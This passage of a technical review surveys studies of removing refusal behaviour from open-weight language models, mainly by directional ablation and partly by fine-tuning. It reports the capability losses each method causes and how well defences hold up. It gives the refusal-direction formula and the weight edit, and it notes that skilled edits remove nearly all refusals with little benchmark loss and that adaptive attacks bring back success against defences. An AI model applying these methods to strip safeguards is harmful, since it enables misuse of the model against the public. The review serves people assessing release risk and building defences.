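| A habit confined to the first few tokens | Little loss, with later text close to the original model's |
| Weights shared with other abilities | A loss that depends on how well the method avoids the shared weights |
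| An outcome of the model's reasoning | A small loss on quick recall and a larger one on problems with many steps |

More than one of these accounts can be true of the same model. Developers may be able to change which ones apply, for example by training the model so that refusal depends on weights its other abilities need. In every case, removing the safeguards cannot recover material that the developer kept out of the pretraining data.

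A large loss of ability after refusals are removed may only show that the removal method was crude. Wei and colleagues got opposite results from the same Llama 2 model, depending on whether their edit spared the weights that ordinary replies needed. A small loss is more informative about the model, provided the test is sensitive enough to detect damage, because it shows that at least one way of removing refusals preserves the ability.

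## Benchmark losses after directional ablation

Directional ablation is a useful test of how separate refusal is from ability because it makes one precisely defined change to the weights. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) and found that scores on general tests hardly changed. Most later measurements are similar, but one edited model lost more than a quarter of its mathematics score, and models that reason at length before answering have generally done worse after the edit.

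### How the edit works

For each token of text, a language model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model uses the list to compute the probability of each possible next token. The activations that researchers record when they look for refusal are snapshots of the residual stream.

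Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

> refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The subtraction should cancel most of what the two sets share, such as being short instructions in English, and leave what distinguishes them. The researchers calculated this difference at many points in the model and chose one of the results. Removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's other behaviour had to change as little as possible. They then scaled it to a length of 1 to get the unit vector r.

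Adding the direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". To remove the direction from an activation x, the researchers subtracted the part of x that lies along r:

> x′ = x − r rᵀ x

The number rᵀx measures how far x extends in the direction of r. In a toy model with two numbers per token, r might be (0.6, 0.8) and x might be (2, 1). Then rᵀx is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and subtracting 2r from x leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has nothing left along r, and the part at right angles to r is unchanged.

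This version has to run alongside the model every time someone uses it. The researchers also found a way to get the same result by changing the weights once:

> W′ = W − r rᵀ W

Here W is a table of weights whose output is added to the residual stream. The edited table, W′, gives the same output minus the part along r. Once every such table is edited this way, no part of the model can add anything along r, so the model behaves exactly as if r were removed from its activations at every step.

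The edit leaves most of the model unchanged, including the weights that each layer uses to read the residual stream and the part of each layer's output at right angles to r. A model with 4,096 numbers per token can still use 4,095 independent directions. A useful feature that points partly along r can also survive, keeping 99.5% of its length if its cosine similarity with r is 0.1 and 87% if it is 0.5. The method uses no example answers, so it cannot give the model knowledge that it lacked.

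The model may still work less well than before. Later layers receive slightly different input and may respond differently, and r may carry information about more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of r is unclear and that it could represent a concept such as harm or danger. Even a small edit can do serious damage. Wei and colleagues ruined a Llama 2 model by removing just one of its 4,096 ranks.

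### The first results

Arditi and colleagues edited 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the edited models with the originals on MMLU, GSM8K and several other tests, including ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. For the largest model in each family, the scores changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

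| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, seven of these scores rose and eight fell, and the average change was almost zero. Chance variation would produce this pattern if the edit had no effect. Among all 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had scores outside the 99% confidence intervals of the original models' scores.

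On TruthfulQA, unlike the other benchmarks, every score in the table fell. The researchers note that many of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. An edited model may therefore answer them differently because the edit changed how it responds to such topics, even if its knowledge is intact. They also cite earlier work in which removing safeguards by fine-tuning lowered scores on the same test. The loss is small, but it matters to anyone who relies on an edited model for accurate answers about contested claims.

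These results are a limited guide to current models. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and none reasons at length before answering. The researchers also left out the chat template, as a public leaderboard did at the time, so they compared how well the models completed plain text. That may not match how well the models answer a user in conversation. The researchers used several measures of coherence because they considered each one flawed in some way.

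### One large loss behind small averages

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tried four ablation tools on 16 models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. Not every tool worked on every model, and benchmarking them all would have taken too much computing time. Before-and-after scores are available for three tools on three models, which makes nine edited models, each from a single run. The changes in their GSM8K scores, in percentage points, were:

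| Original model | Original score | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58% | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

The average change was −0.13 points with tool B and −0.28 with tool C, which suggests that ablation barely reduces performance. With tool A it was −7.81, mostly because of one model, Yi 1.5 9B, whose GSM8K score fell from 70.89% to 52.08%, a relative loss of 26.5%. The standard error of a GSM8K score in this study was about 1.3 points, so the choice of questions cannot explain a fall of 18.81 points, though it could easily explain the same model's 1.51-point gain with tool B.

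A single summary figure would be misleading. The median of the nine changes is −0.38 points and the mean is −2.74, but one model lost more than a quarter of its score. Someone deciding whether to release a model's weights would want to know that most edits lower the score only slightly, because a misuser can try several and keep the best. Someone who downloads a model with its safeguards removed, choosing at random, has more reason to care about the worst case.

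The same edited Yi model lost only 1.56 points on MMLU, so a test of knowledge would not have revealed the damage. It lost 1.54 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. These were the largest losses on either test among the nine models. First-token divergence was also a poor guide to the damage. DeepSeek 7B had the lowest divergence of the eight models for which Young reports it, yet it lost 4.47 points on GSM8K after the edit.

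Young suggests that the parts of a model that do mathematics may overlap with those that produce refusals. If so, tools can avoid at least part of the overlap, because tools B and C left the Yi model's mathematics score almost unchanged. But the main results include refusal counts only for tool A, which left the Yi model refusing 25 of 100 harmful requests. Tools B and C may have done less damage because they removed less of the refusal behaviour.

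### Forty-two edits of newer models

Young's 2026 study covers more models and a wider range of tests. It includes 42 edited versions of ten original models, the largest with 32 billion parameters and the newest from August 2026. Thirty-two of the edits removed one or more refusal directions. The other ten used an optimisation method that adjusts the weights without targeting a specific direction, so the study does not test directional ablation alone.

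Each model took five tests: MBPP, IFEval, all of HumanEval, and parts of MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. MBPP, in the version used here, has 500 short Python programming tasks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Reasoning mode was off, so the models could write out some working but not the long chains of thought that some of them normally produce.

Averaged over the five tests, the change in score ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. Of the 210 individual scores, only two moved by more than 8 points, and both were losses on MBPP. The larger loss, 13.2 points, was in a version of OLMo 2 32B edited with the optimisation method. The other was 8.4 points, in a version of Gemma 4 31B from which Young had removed several directions at once. Averages soften such losses, because a fall of 8.4 points on one test lowers the average of five by only 1.7. (A corrected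 form of the edit, which Young tested separately, did much more damage and cost Gemma 4 31B an average of 21.4 points.)

Young's selection method favoured models with small losses. For each original model and method, software tried many versions of the edit, and Young kept the one with the fewest refusals among those whose first-token divergence stayed below a limit. More aggressive edits were therefore unlikely to qualify. The selected models still refused 31.5% of harmful prompts on average, according to an AI judge, compared with 80.2% for the originals. One edit of Gemma 4 31B left the model refusing about as often as before, so its benchmark results don't show how removing refusal affects the model's abilities.

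Young also tested eight abliterated models that other people had published, and four of them refused less often than any version Young had selected from the same original. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of harmful prompts, against 14.0% for Young's best version, and one of Olmo 3.1 32B refused 0.7%, against 10.8%. All four had average test scores within a point of their originals'. Abliteration can therefore remove nearly all refusals from a recent model of this size without a noticeable loss on tests with short answers. People may publish only their more successful attempts, so these models are better evidence of what a skilled person can achieve than of what usually happens.

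### Removing a random direction instead

A model might lose ability because it no longer has its refusal direction or simply because someone altered its weights. The way to separate these explanations is to remove a random direction from the same weights and compare the results. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* includes this control for six models, each of which answered 1,000 MMLU questions. The last two columns give the change in percentage points:

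| Model | Original score | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

On average, removing the refusal direction lowered the score by 0.1 points, and removing a random direction raised it by 0.1. Only Qwen3-32B had a notable loss, of 2.1 percentage points, or 2.8% of the original model's score. (The paper mislabels the 2.1 points as a percentage of the original score.) The standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so even this loss could be due to chance.

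A random direction is a demanding standard for comparison because removing it should do very little. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it will usually be nearly at right angles to any particular feature the model uses. If the refusal direction were important for recalling facts, removing it should have reduced these models' recall more than removing a random direction did. However, answers were limited to four tokens, so the comparison covers only quick recall.

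### Models that reason at length

Yamaguchi and colleagues found losses in four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and these are harder to dismiss. They gave the original and edited models three demanding tests: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students; GPQA Diamond; and a reduced version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The edited models did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically losing between 5% and 30% of the original model's score.

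If the edit had no effect and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, ten or more losses out of 12 would occur only about 2% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure implies, because the three results for each model come from the same edit and are not fully independent. The size of any one loss is less certain than the overall tendency. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and for a model that would normally solve 15 of them, one extra mistake is a relative loss of almost 7%.

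Several features of the experiment could have made the losses larger than those in other studies. Yamaguchi and colleagues derived two refusal directions for each model, one from the end of the prompt, as in earlier work, and one from the whole chain of thought. The two were generally not very similar, and the researchers removed the chain-of-thought direction for the three ability tests. A direction averaged over reasoning text may include more of what the model needs in order to reason. These models may also be more sensitive to any change, a possibility the researchers did not test by removing a random direction for comparison.

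Some of the loss may also come from edited models that never reached an answer. On harmful prompts, more chains of thought ran past the length limit after the edit, and gpt-oss-20b sometimes repeated itself endlessly or produced gibberish. Removing the direction taken from the end of the prompt raised that model's share of unfinished responses from 2.4% to 39.9%. With the direction taken from the chain of thought, its share was 4.1%, and the other three models' shares rose by 0.6 to 2.3 points. If those rates were similar on the ability tests, unfinished answers would explain at most a small part of the loss. In Young's main study, by contrast, no more than 0.6% of any edited model's responses were empty, repetitive or unreadable.

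The edits to the reasoning models also removed most refusals. After Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the direction from the chain of thought, the share of responses that counted as refusals fell from 93.4% to 3.5% in gpt-oss-20b and to between 0.4% and 7.5% in the other three models. The thoroughness of the edits alone does not explain the loss of ability, because the published models in Young's study refused even less often in some cases and lost almost nothing on short answers.

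### Why long answers may suffer more

An edit can disturb a model slightly without changing its answer to a multiple-choice question. If the edit lowers the probability of the right option from 70% to 60%, that option is still the most likely and the score stays the same. The model has to recall one thing and make one choice, so a small disturbance has few chances to change the result.

A long solution gives a model many chances to make a mistake, and a mistake in one step can spoil everything that follows. Suppose an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%. For a one-step problem, this is a relative loss of only 1%. For a problem with 20 steps, the chance of getting them all right falls from 82% to 67%, a relative loss of 18%. With 50 steps, it falls from 61% to 36%, a relative loss of 40%. Reasoning models can notice and correct their mistakes, so their losses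 should grow more slowly. Young gives a similar explanation for the greater sensitivity of GSM8K, where one faulty intermediate result can lead to a wrong final answer.

The measurements fit this account only loosely. GSM8K problems take several steps, yet most edited models kept their scores. None of the 42 models in Young's 2026 study lost more than 8 points on GSM8K, even though Young made them with a later version of tool A, the tool that had lowered Yi 1.5 9B's score by 18.81 points. Answer length evidently matters less than the specific combination of model and edit, at least for problems of this difficulty.

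The worst results on ordinary tests came from edits more elaborate than the original method. Tool A searches automatically for how strongly to edit each layer, the optimisation method does not use a refusal direction, and the edit that lowered Gemma 4 31B's score by 8.4 points removed several directions. Most of the 42 models also had elaborate edits and lost little, so complexity does not always cause damage. But the small losses that Arditi and colleagues measured were for one kind of edit, and they may not apply to everything now called abliteration.

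A direct test would compare an edited model's scores on the same problems with its reasoning mode on and off, then repeat the comparison with a random direction removed instead. If the refusal direction were especially important for long reasoning, removing it would lower scores much more with reasoning on than off, while removing a random direction would not. None of these studies included this test, so it is unclear whether the extra loss in reasoning models comes from longer answers, the choice of direction or the way these particular models learned to reason.

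### What remains untested in larger models

The largest model in any of these studies is Qwen 72B, which Arditi and colleagues edited in 2024. They found no sign that bigger models lose more. MMLU scores changed by only 0.1 points in both 70-billion-parameter Llama models. But they caution that their findings may not hold for larger models. More recent studies used smaller models, up to 32 billion parameters with reasoning off and 20 billion with reasoning on.

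Some open-weight models are much bigger. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than nine times as many as Qwen 72B. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which parts of each layer consist of many separate networks and only a few of them process any given token. Of the models these studies scored before and after an edit, only gpt-oss-20b has this design. It was also the most prone to endless repetition after an edit, but one model is not enough to tell whether the design was responsible.

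A larger model could be more robust, because it has more dimensions in which to keep refusal separate from other abilities. It could instead be more fragile if its developer trained it to reason about safety rules, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-20b, and that training made refusal depend on the same processes as other reasoning. We can't tell from the existing measurements which is more likely. Almost all of them also use self-contained questions, whereas a misuser might want help with a project that takes many exchanges or a large amount of code. Young lists long conversations and long documents among the conditions the 2025 comparison did not cover. If small errors accumulate over many steps, an edited model would be most likely to fall behind the original on these longer tasks.

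## Why ablation damages other abilities, and what limits the damage

Directional ablation is meant to remove refusal and leave everything else as it was. It can damage other abilities because the estimated direction contains more than refusal, or because the edit changes the size of a layer's output, removes several directions where one might be enough, or reaches layers that do unrelated work. Researchers and hobbyists have published variants that address each of these problems, but few people other than the inventors have tested whether they do less damage.

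### A direction that contains more than refusal

Researchers estimate the refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests, which may differ in more than harmfulness. For example, if more of the harmful requests ask for computer code, the direction will include part of what the model uses to represent code, and ablation will remove that too.

In the toy model with two numbers per token, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (2, 1) left (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the first number holds ordinary content and only the second relates to refusal. The edit then cut the ordinary content from 2 to 0.8. Removing a cleaner direction, (0, 1), would have left (2, 0), with the ordinary content intact.

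One published variant of ablation first subtracts from the refusal direction its overlap with the average activation on harmless requests. In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Cristofano (2026) also estimated separate directions for abilities such as logic and coding, and for features of style, then subtracted the refusal direction's overlap with them. In one small Qwen model, the raw refusal direction had a cosine similarity of −0.22 with the logic direction and 0.18 with the coding direction. These overlaps are modest. A feature with a similarity of −0.22 to the removed direction keeps about 98% of its length, so any serious damage would have to build up over many features or layers.

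Cristofano compared the two edits on Wikipedia text, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts what comes next. Standard ablation raised perplexity in all five models tested, by 0.05 to 1.57. The cleaned edit never raised it by more than 0.06, and models with that edit refused at most 2% of harmful requests. But Cristofano did not measure accuracy on any test. The results for mathematics and programming text cover the original models and the cleaned edits but not standard ablation, so they don't show that cleaning protected either ability. The cleaned edit also differed from the standard one in other ways, which may explain part of its advantage.

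There may be a limit to how much ordinary content can be removed from the refusal direction, because some content that looks incidental may be part of what makes the edit work. Young cites an experiment that used harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, which should have cancelled out much of the ordinary content. The resulting direction did not control refusal.

### Outputs of the wrong size

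Removing part of a layer's output also makes the output smaller. In the toy model, the activation's length falls from about 2.2 to 1. The length usually falls much less in a space with thousands of dimensions, but later layers were trained on activations of a certain size and may respond differently when that size changes. Norm-preserving variants compensate by restoring each row of weights to its original length after the edit.

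Young compared a plain edit of ten models with a second edit that also preserved norms and removed the harmless component. Both edits had to stay under the same limit on first-token divergence, and the second left fewer refusals in all ten models.

That doesn't establish that it damaged the models' abilities less. Neither edit changed any model's score by more than 8 points on any of the five tests, so the refinements had little damage to prevent. Because the two refinements were applied together, it's also unclear from the comparison which of them helped. Young calls the existing evidence for such refinements thin, since it comes mainly from blog posts and from preprints that tested models with at most 14 billion parameters.

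### The corrected edit of Gemma 4 31B

The clearest failure came from an attempt to make ablation more complete. Recent Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output to a standard size and multiply each number in it by its own learned factor, called a gain, before adding the output to the residual stream. This can bring back what the edit removed. In the toy model, the edited output (0.8, −0.6) has no component along the refusal direction, but gains of 1 and 2 turn it into (0.8, −1.2), which has one.

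Young wrote a version of the refined edit that allows for the gains and applied it to four models of this type. Refusals fell in all four, by between 3.1 and 19.9 percentage points compared with the uncorrected edit. The largest fall was in Gemma 4 31B, which went from refusing 40.4% of harmful requests to refusing about 20.5%. The same model's test scores changed as follows:

| Test | Change from the original model |
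|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | −53.0 points |
| MBPP (programming) | −33.6 points |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −10.4 points |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | −9.7 points |
| Average, including GSM8K | −21.4 points |

The drop on HumanEval means the model failed about 87 more of the 164 tasks. Its GSM8K score hardly changed, judging by the average, so the edit would have looked harmless in a test of grade-school mathematics alone. OLMo 2 32B lost 8.1 points on average after the same correction, again mostly in programming. No score changed by more than 8 points in the other two models.

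Young did not establish why Gemma 4 was damaged so much. Many of the gains are close to zero, so cancelling the refusal component after such uneven multiplication may require large changes elsewhere in the output. Coding ability may have declined most because a single wrong symbol can make a program fail.

Gemma 4's loss of programming ability seems to have come from the way the corrected edit changed the weights, not from the loss of the refusal mechanism itself. Young also edited the same model with the optimisation method, which does not use a refusal direction. That version refused only 0.6% of harmful requests, and none of its five scores changed by more than 8 points. The corrected edit removed less refusal and did far more damage, though each result comes from a single edited model.

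### Several directions at once

If different kinds of harmful request trigger refusal through different directions, removing one direction may leave some refusals in place. Some variants of ablation therefore group harmful requests by their activations, estimate a direction for each group and remove them all. Removing five of 4,096 directions leaves 99.9% of them, so the damage depends less on how many are removed than on what else they carry. Each additional estimated direction increases the risk of removing ordinary content as well.

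Young's edit of this kind lowered Gemma 4 31B's score on MBPP, a programming benchmark, by 8.4 points, but the model still refused 67.8% of harmful requests.

Removing refusal more broadly can also take away behaviour that users want. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, researchers removed a direction derived from safety refusals. The models stopped refusing most harmful requests, but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in other categories, such as questions with missing information or no supported answer. Removing a single direction derived from a mixture of all 11 categories of refusal suppressed refusals of nearly every kind. A model that no longer declines unanswerable questions may make up answers instead.

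### Layers that do other work

The original method edits every weight matrix that adds to the residual stream, in every layer. If refusal depends mainly on some layers, editing the others risks damage for little benefit. Newer variants edit fewer layers or vary the strength of the edit by layer. All of the direction-based edits in Young's study varied in strength by layer, so the study had no uniform edit for comparison and cannot show how much varying the strength helped.

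Another variant restricts the edit to parts of the weights that a sample of harmless requests does not use. In principle, the model then processes those requests exactly as before. But if harmful and harmless requests use the same parts, the restriction also prevents the removal of refusal. Young planned to test this variant but dropped it from the study because the available software applied the restriction in a place where it guaranteed nothing.

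The optimisation method includes a similar aim in its calculation. It changes the weights so that a layer's outputs for harmful requests resemble its outputs for harmless ones, while the outputs for harmless requests stay as close as possible to the original. In Young's tests, it worked well on Gemma 4 31B but lowered OLMo 2 32B's MBPP score by 13.2 points. Young notes that the method may fit its sample of requests too closely. A sample of everyday instructions may do little to protect an ability such as programming.

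### Losses that vary from task to task

A small average loss in ability can hide a large loss in one field. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) studied EdgeRunner 20B, a version of gpt-oss-20b that their company, EdgeRunner AI, had trained for military use. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe, and the original model answered only 3% of them. The researchers then used ablation to make 24 versions, ranging from almost unchanged to heavily damaged, and ran them on ten military tests and seven general ones.

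Four of the versions show the pattern. The last four columns give the relative change in score from the original model. The C-130 is a military transport aircraft. The combat medic column covers one of three tests on that subject.

| Veterans' questions answered | Average of military tests | Combat medic | C-130 | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −0.1% | −3.6% | −2.3% |
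| 79.6% | −4.8% | +0.1% | −16.2% | −3.0% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −12.2% | −24.0% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% | −34.2% | −35.4% | −45.5% | −10.3% |

In the version that answered 79.6% of the questions, the C-130 score fell by 16.2%, while the combat medic score was essentially unchanged. The mildest edit barely changed the model but still moved individual military scores by between −5.5% and +3.9%, so small differences mean little. But the C-130 score was also down by more than 10% in every version with a stronger edit, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

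The damage also rose steeply as the model refused less. Raising the share of questions answered from 3% to 69.5% lowered scores on the military tests by an average of 2%, and raising it to 93.1% lowered them by 14.3%. The most heavily edited version answered fewer questions than that and scored much worse on the tests, so at some point further editing only damaged the model.

FitzGerald and colleagues looked at problems that the original model had solved and a heavily edited version had not. The edited model's reasoning was as long as the original's but wrong more often, which suggests that the losses did not come from answers being cut off. They found no clear pattern in which problems the edited model got wrong. GSM8K scores did not fall by a statistically significant amount at any edit strength, while TruthfulQA scores fell by up to 21.8%.

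Outsiders cannot easily check the military results, because the tests are private. EdgeRunner AI also has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that military models need specialised training from an earlier stage. But the general tests are public, and those scores also fell as the edits became stronger.

### Why a low divergence is weak reassurance

Software for removing safeguards commonly uses first-token divergence to judge whether an edit has harmed the model. The corrected edit of Gemma 4 31B passed this check, but the model still lost more than half of HumanEval's 164 tasks. Young found that divergence over the whole answer correlated more strongly with the change in test scores (−0.48) than first-token divergence did (−0.03).

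The first token of an answer often has little to do with ability. A damaged model may begin a program normally and make its first error in the tenth line. The whole-answer measure covers these later tokens as well as the first.

Young's selection method probably weakened the first-token correlation too. The study excluded edits with a high first-token divergence, and it's hard to detect a relationship when one of the two quantities barely varies. The relationship is easy to see in FitzGerald and colleagues' experiment, which covered a wider range. As the divergence reported by the software rose from 0.43 to 1.22 to 2.62, the average loss on military tests rose from 2.0% to 14.3% to 34.2%.

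A high divergence is therefore a warning of damage, but a low one doesn't mean that the model is unharmed. FitzGerald and colleagues also tested an edited version of Gemma 3 12B that someone else had published. Its reported divergence was 0.10, yet its scores on the seven general tests fell by an average of 12.3%, including a 27.8% fall on GPQA Diamond. At the same divergence, EdgeRunner 20B had lost only 0.3% on those tests, although it had also kept nearly all of its refusals.

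Whole-answer divergence is a better guide to lost ability, but far from a sufficient one. Its rank correlation of −0.48 accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the models' ranking by lost ability, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.66 to −0.24. Young calculated the divergence from answers to ordinary, harmless prompts, which may not reveal damage to a specialised skill.

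### Changes in judgement

Ablation can also change how a model decides when there is no clearly right answer, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure. Fafuła designed a share-price experiment to detect this. A Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3 model and an edited version of each read the same reports and debates about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. For each of 18 weeks, each of the four models predicted five times whether each company's shares would rise or fall, for a total of 21,600 predictions. Weekly price movements are nearly random, so a consistent difference between an original and its edited version should reflect inclination more than skill. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

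The edited Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Before collecting the data, Fafuła had registered the prediction that edited models would be more optimistic. The gap appeared in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell, so a rising market does not explain it.

The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 1. After the edit, the average rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. The rise in Qwen is the more important finding because the fall in Gemma is so small, though Fafuła emphasises that the two changes go in opposite directions. When asked to criticise their own decisions, both edited models used fewer words that expressed uncertainty.

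A test of instruction-following would have shown little of this. All four models gave every reply in the required format. The main decline was in how often the edited Gemma model named a specific price or level that would change its decision, which fell from 95% of decisions to 85%. None of the models showed any skill at picking shares.

The refusal direction may also represent danger, as Arditi and colleagues suggested, so removing it could make the model more optimistic by reducing the weight it gives to risks. That would not explain why Gemma became slightly less confident. Fafuła did not remove a random direction for comparison, so any change to the weights might cause a similar shift. Both edited models came from the same publisher, whose exact procedure is not public, and the experiment used one task in one language. Even so, someone who relies on an edited model's judgement may get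 more optimistic advice, including on subjects unrelated to refusal.

### Making removal more expensive

If removing refusal does more damage when refusal shares directions with other abilities, a developer could deliberately train the model to make them overlap. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried to do this by changing what a refusal looks like. Most refusals are short and formulaic, which the researchers believed concentrates them in one easily removed direction. They trained three small models to give extended refusals, which begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline to help and explain why. They then applied single-direction ablation to these models and to the versions with ordinary refusals:

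| Model | Refusals after ablation, ordinary | Refusals after ablation, extended | MMLU change from ablation, ordinary | MMLU change from ablation, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | −0.7 points | −4.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | −1.6 points | −0.5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | −1.3 points | −5.2 points |

The defence's extra training lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. In two of the three models, ablation then lowered scores by about 5 points and removed very few refusals. An AI judge also found that some of the ablated models' text no longer made sense, including 11% of the Llama model's responses, whereas the ordinary models stayed fully coherent. These results fit the idea that extended refusals depend on directions that other abilities use. The larger Qwen model fits this idea less well, because it lost almost nothing on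 MMLU and still refused. The edit may have missed most of that model's refusal mechanism, and a better-aimed one might succeed.

The refusal rates may also be too high. The judge classified responses as safe or unsafe, so it could have counted a response as a refusal when it gave the neutral overview but ended before declining.

Other defences prepare the model for ablation during training. *Abliteration-resistant tuning*, described in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), simulates an ablation attack at each stage and trains the model to stay safe after it. This lowered the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%. A different defence adds a decoy signal, so that an attacker who tries to estimate the refusal direction removes the decoy instead. Young reports that it cut the success rate of one attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. According to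 *Fool's Gold* (2026), attackers who adapted their estimate to the defence brought the rate back to 65%.

*Fool's Gold* proposes a defence in which the developer trains the model so that, once someone has removed its refusals, most of its answers to hazardous requests are false. Removing the refusals is as easy as before, but the resulting model is less useful to a criminal.

It is hard to say how well these defences would hold up against a determined attacker. *INSEP* (2026), which surveys earlier evaluations, found that researchers had tested each defence against at most one ablation attack. Abu Shairah and colleagues, for instance, tested their defence only against the removal of a single direction. Young points out that defences designed to hide or protect a refusal direction may work less well against methods that don't look for one.

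An attacker can also get around a defence against one method by using another. Young cites tests on Llama 3.1 8B in which defences against fine-tuning gave little protection against ablation, which still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time when the attacker could try many edits and keep the best. Defences against ablation also appear to give little protection against fine-tuning. *INSEP* reports that after brief fine-tuning on harmful examples, every defended version of a small Llama model ended up within 0.07 of the undefended model on a harm scale from 0 to 1.

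## Capability costs of removing safeguards by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change any weight if doing so makes the answers in its training examples more probable, including weights that other abilities depend on, while directional ablation removes only one calculated direction. When researchers tried both methods on the same models, the ablated versions lost very little on multiple-choice tests or in the quality of their written answers. The fine-tuned versions mostly kept their test scores but wrote noticeably worse answers, and careless fine-tuning can do far more damage than that.

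### How further training costs ability

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make each example answer more probable. This process doesn't reward the model for keeping abilities that the examples don't use. If the adjusted weights also contribute to such an ability, it may get worse, an effect known as forgetting.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derived an upper limit on forgetting for training that keeps the weights close to where they started. In simplified form:

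> error on earlier material after training ≤ error before training + sensitivity × distance moved

Error is how poorly the model predicts the earlier material, and sensitivity is the fastest rate at which that error can change near the original weights. The error can rise by at most the sensitivity times the distance the weights move. For example, if the sensitivity is 2 and the weights move by 0.1, the limit is 0.2. Forgetting therefore stays small when the weights move only a little, unless the model is very sensitive. Because this is only an upper limit, a large move may not cause forgetting.

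Chen and colleagues wanted to explain why ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety, but the earlier training material in their experiments was a general set of instructions for tasks such as summarising and reasoning, so their results also apply to ordinary skills. Keeping the weights close to their original values preserved what a Llama 2 model had already learned, but limited how well it learned anything new. That limit matters less for removing refusals, which may require little new learning. Qi and colleagues found that a few training steps were enough to remove refusals, and mainly changed how answers began.

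How well a model performs after fine-tuning depends on the quality of the example answers as well as the amount of training. The model learns to imitate their length, tone and mistakes along with their compliance. If a weaker model or a hurried person wrote them, a strong model learns to give worse answers than it is capable of. If nearly all of them are short, it may give short replies to questions that need long ones, leaving out information it could still provide.

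Fine-tuning can also make a model's replies so uniform that they are useless. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on a mixture of general instructions and safety-related examples while testing defences against fine-tuning. When they put a few worked examples before each test question, the model repeated an answer from one of the examples instead of answering the question. Without worked examples, it scored 3% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score about 10%. The original model had scored about 45% on the usual version of the test. This training was not meant to remove the model's refusals, but training that is could have the same effect.

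Training on a small set of examples also risks damaging a model's abilities. If training continues after the model has learned to comply, the model starts to memorise the examples, and its weights change more than necessary. Hossain and colleagues searched for the versions of each model that gave the most harmful answers, whatever the damage to its abilities. In one case, training that updated all of Qwen3-8B's weights lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, erasing more than four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. The search did not isolate the effect of the size of the weight changes, so other features of the training may have contributed to the drop.

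### Why low-rank updates tend to forget less

Most studies of removal by fine-tuning use a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, write the output of an adapted layer as:

> output = Wx + BAx

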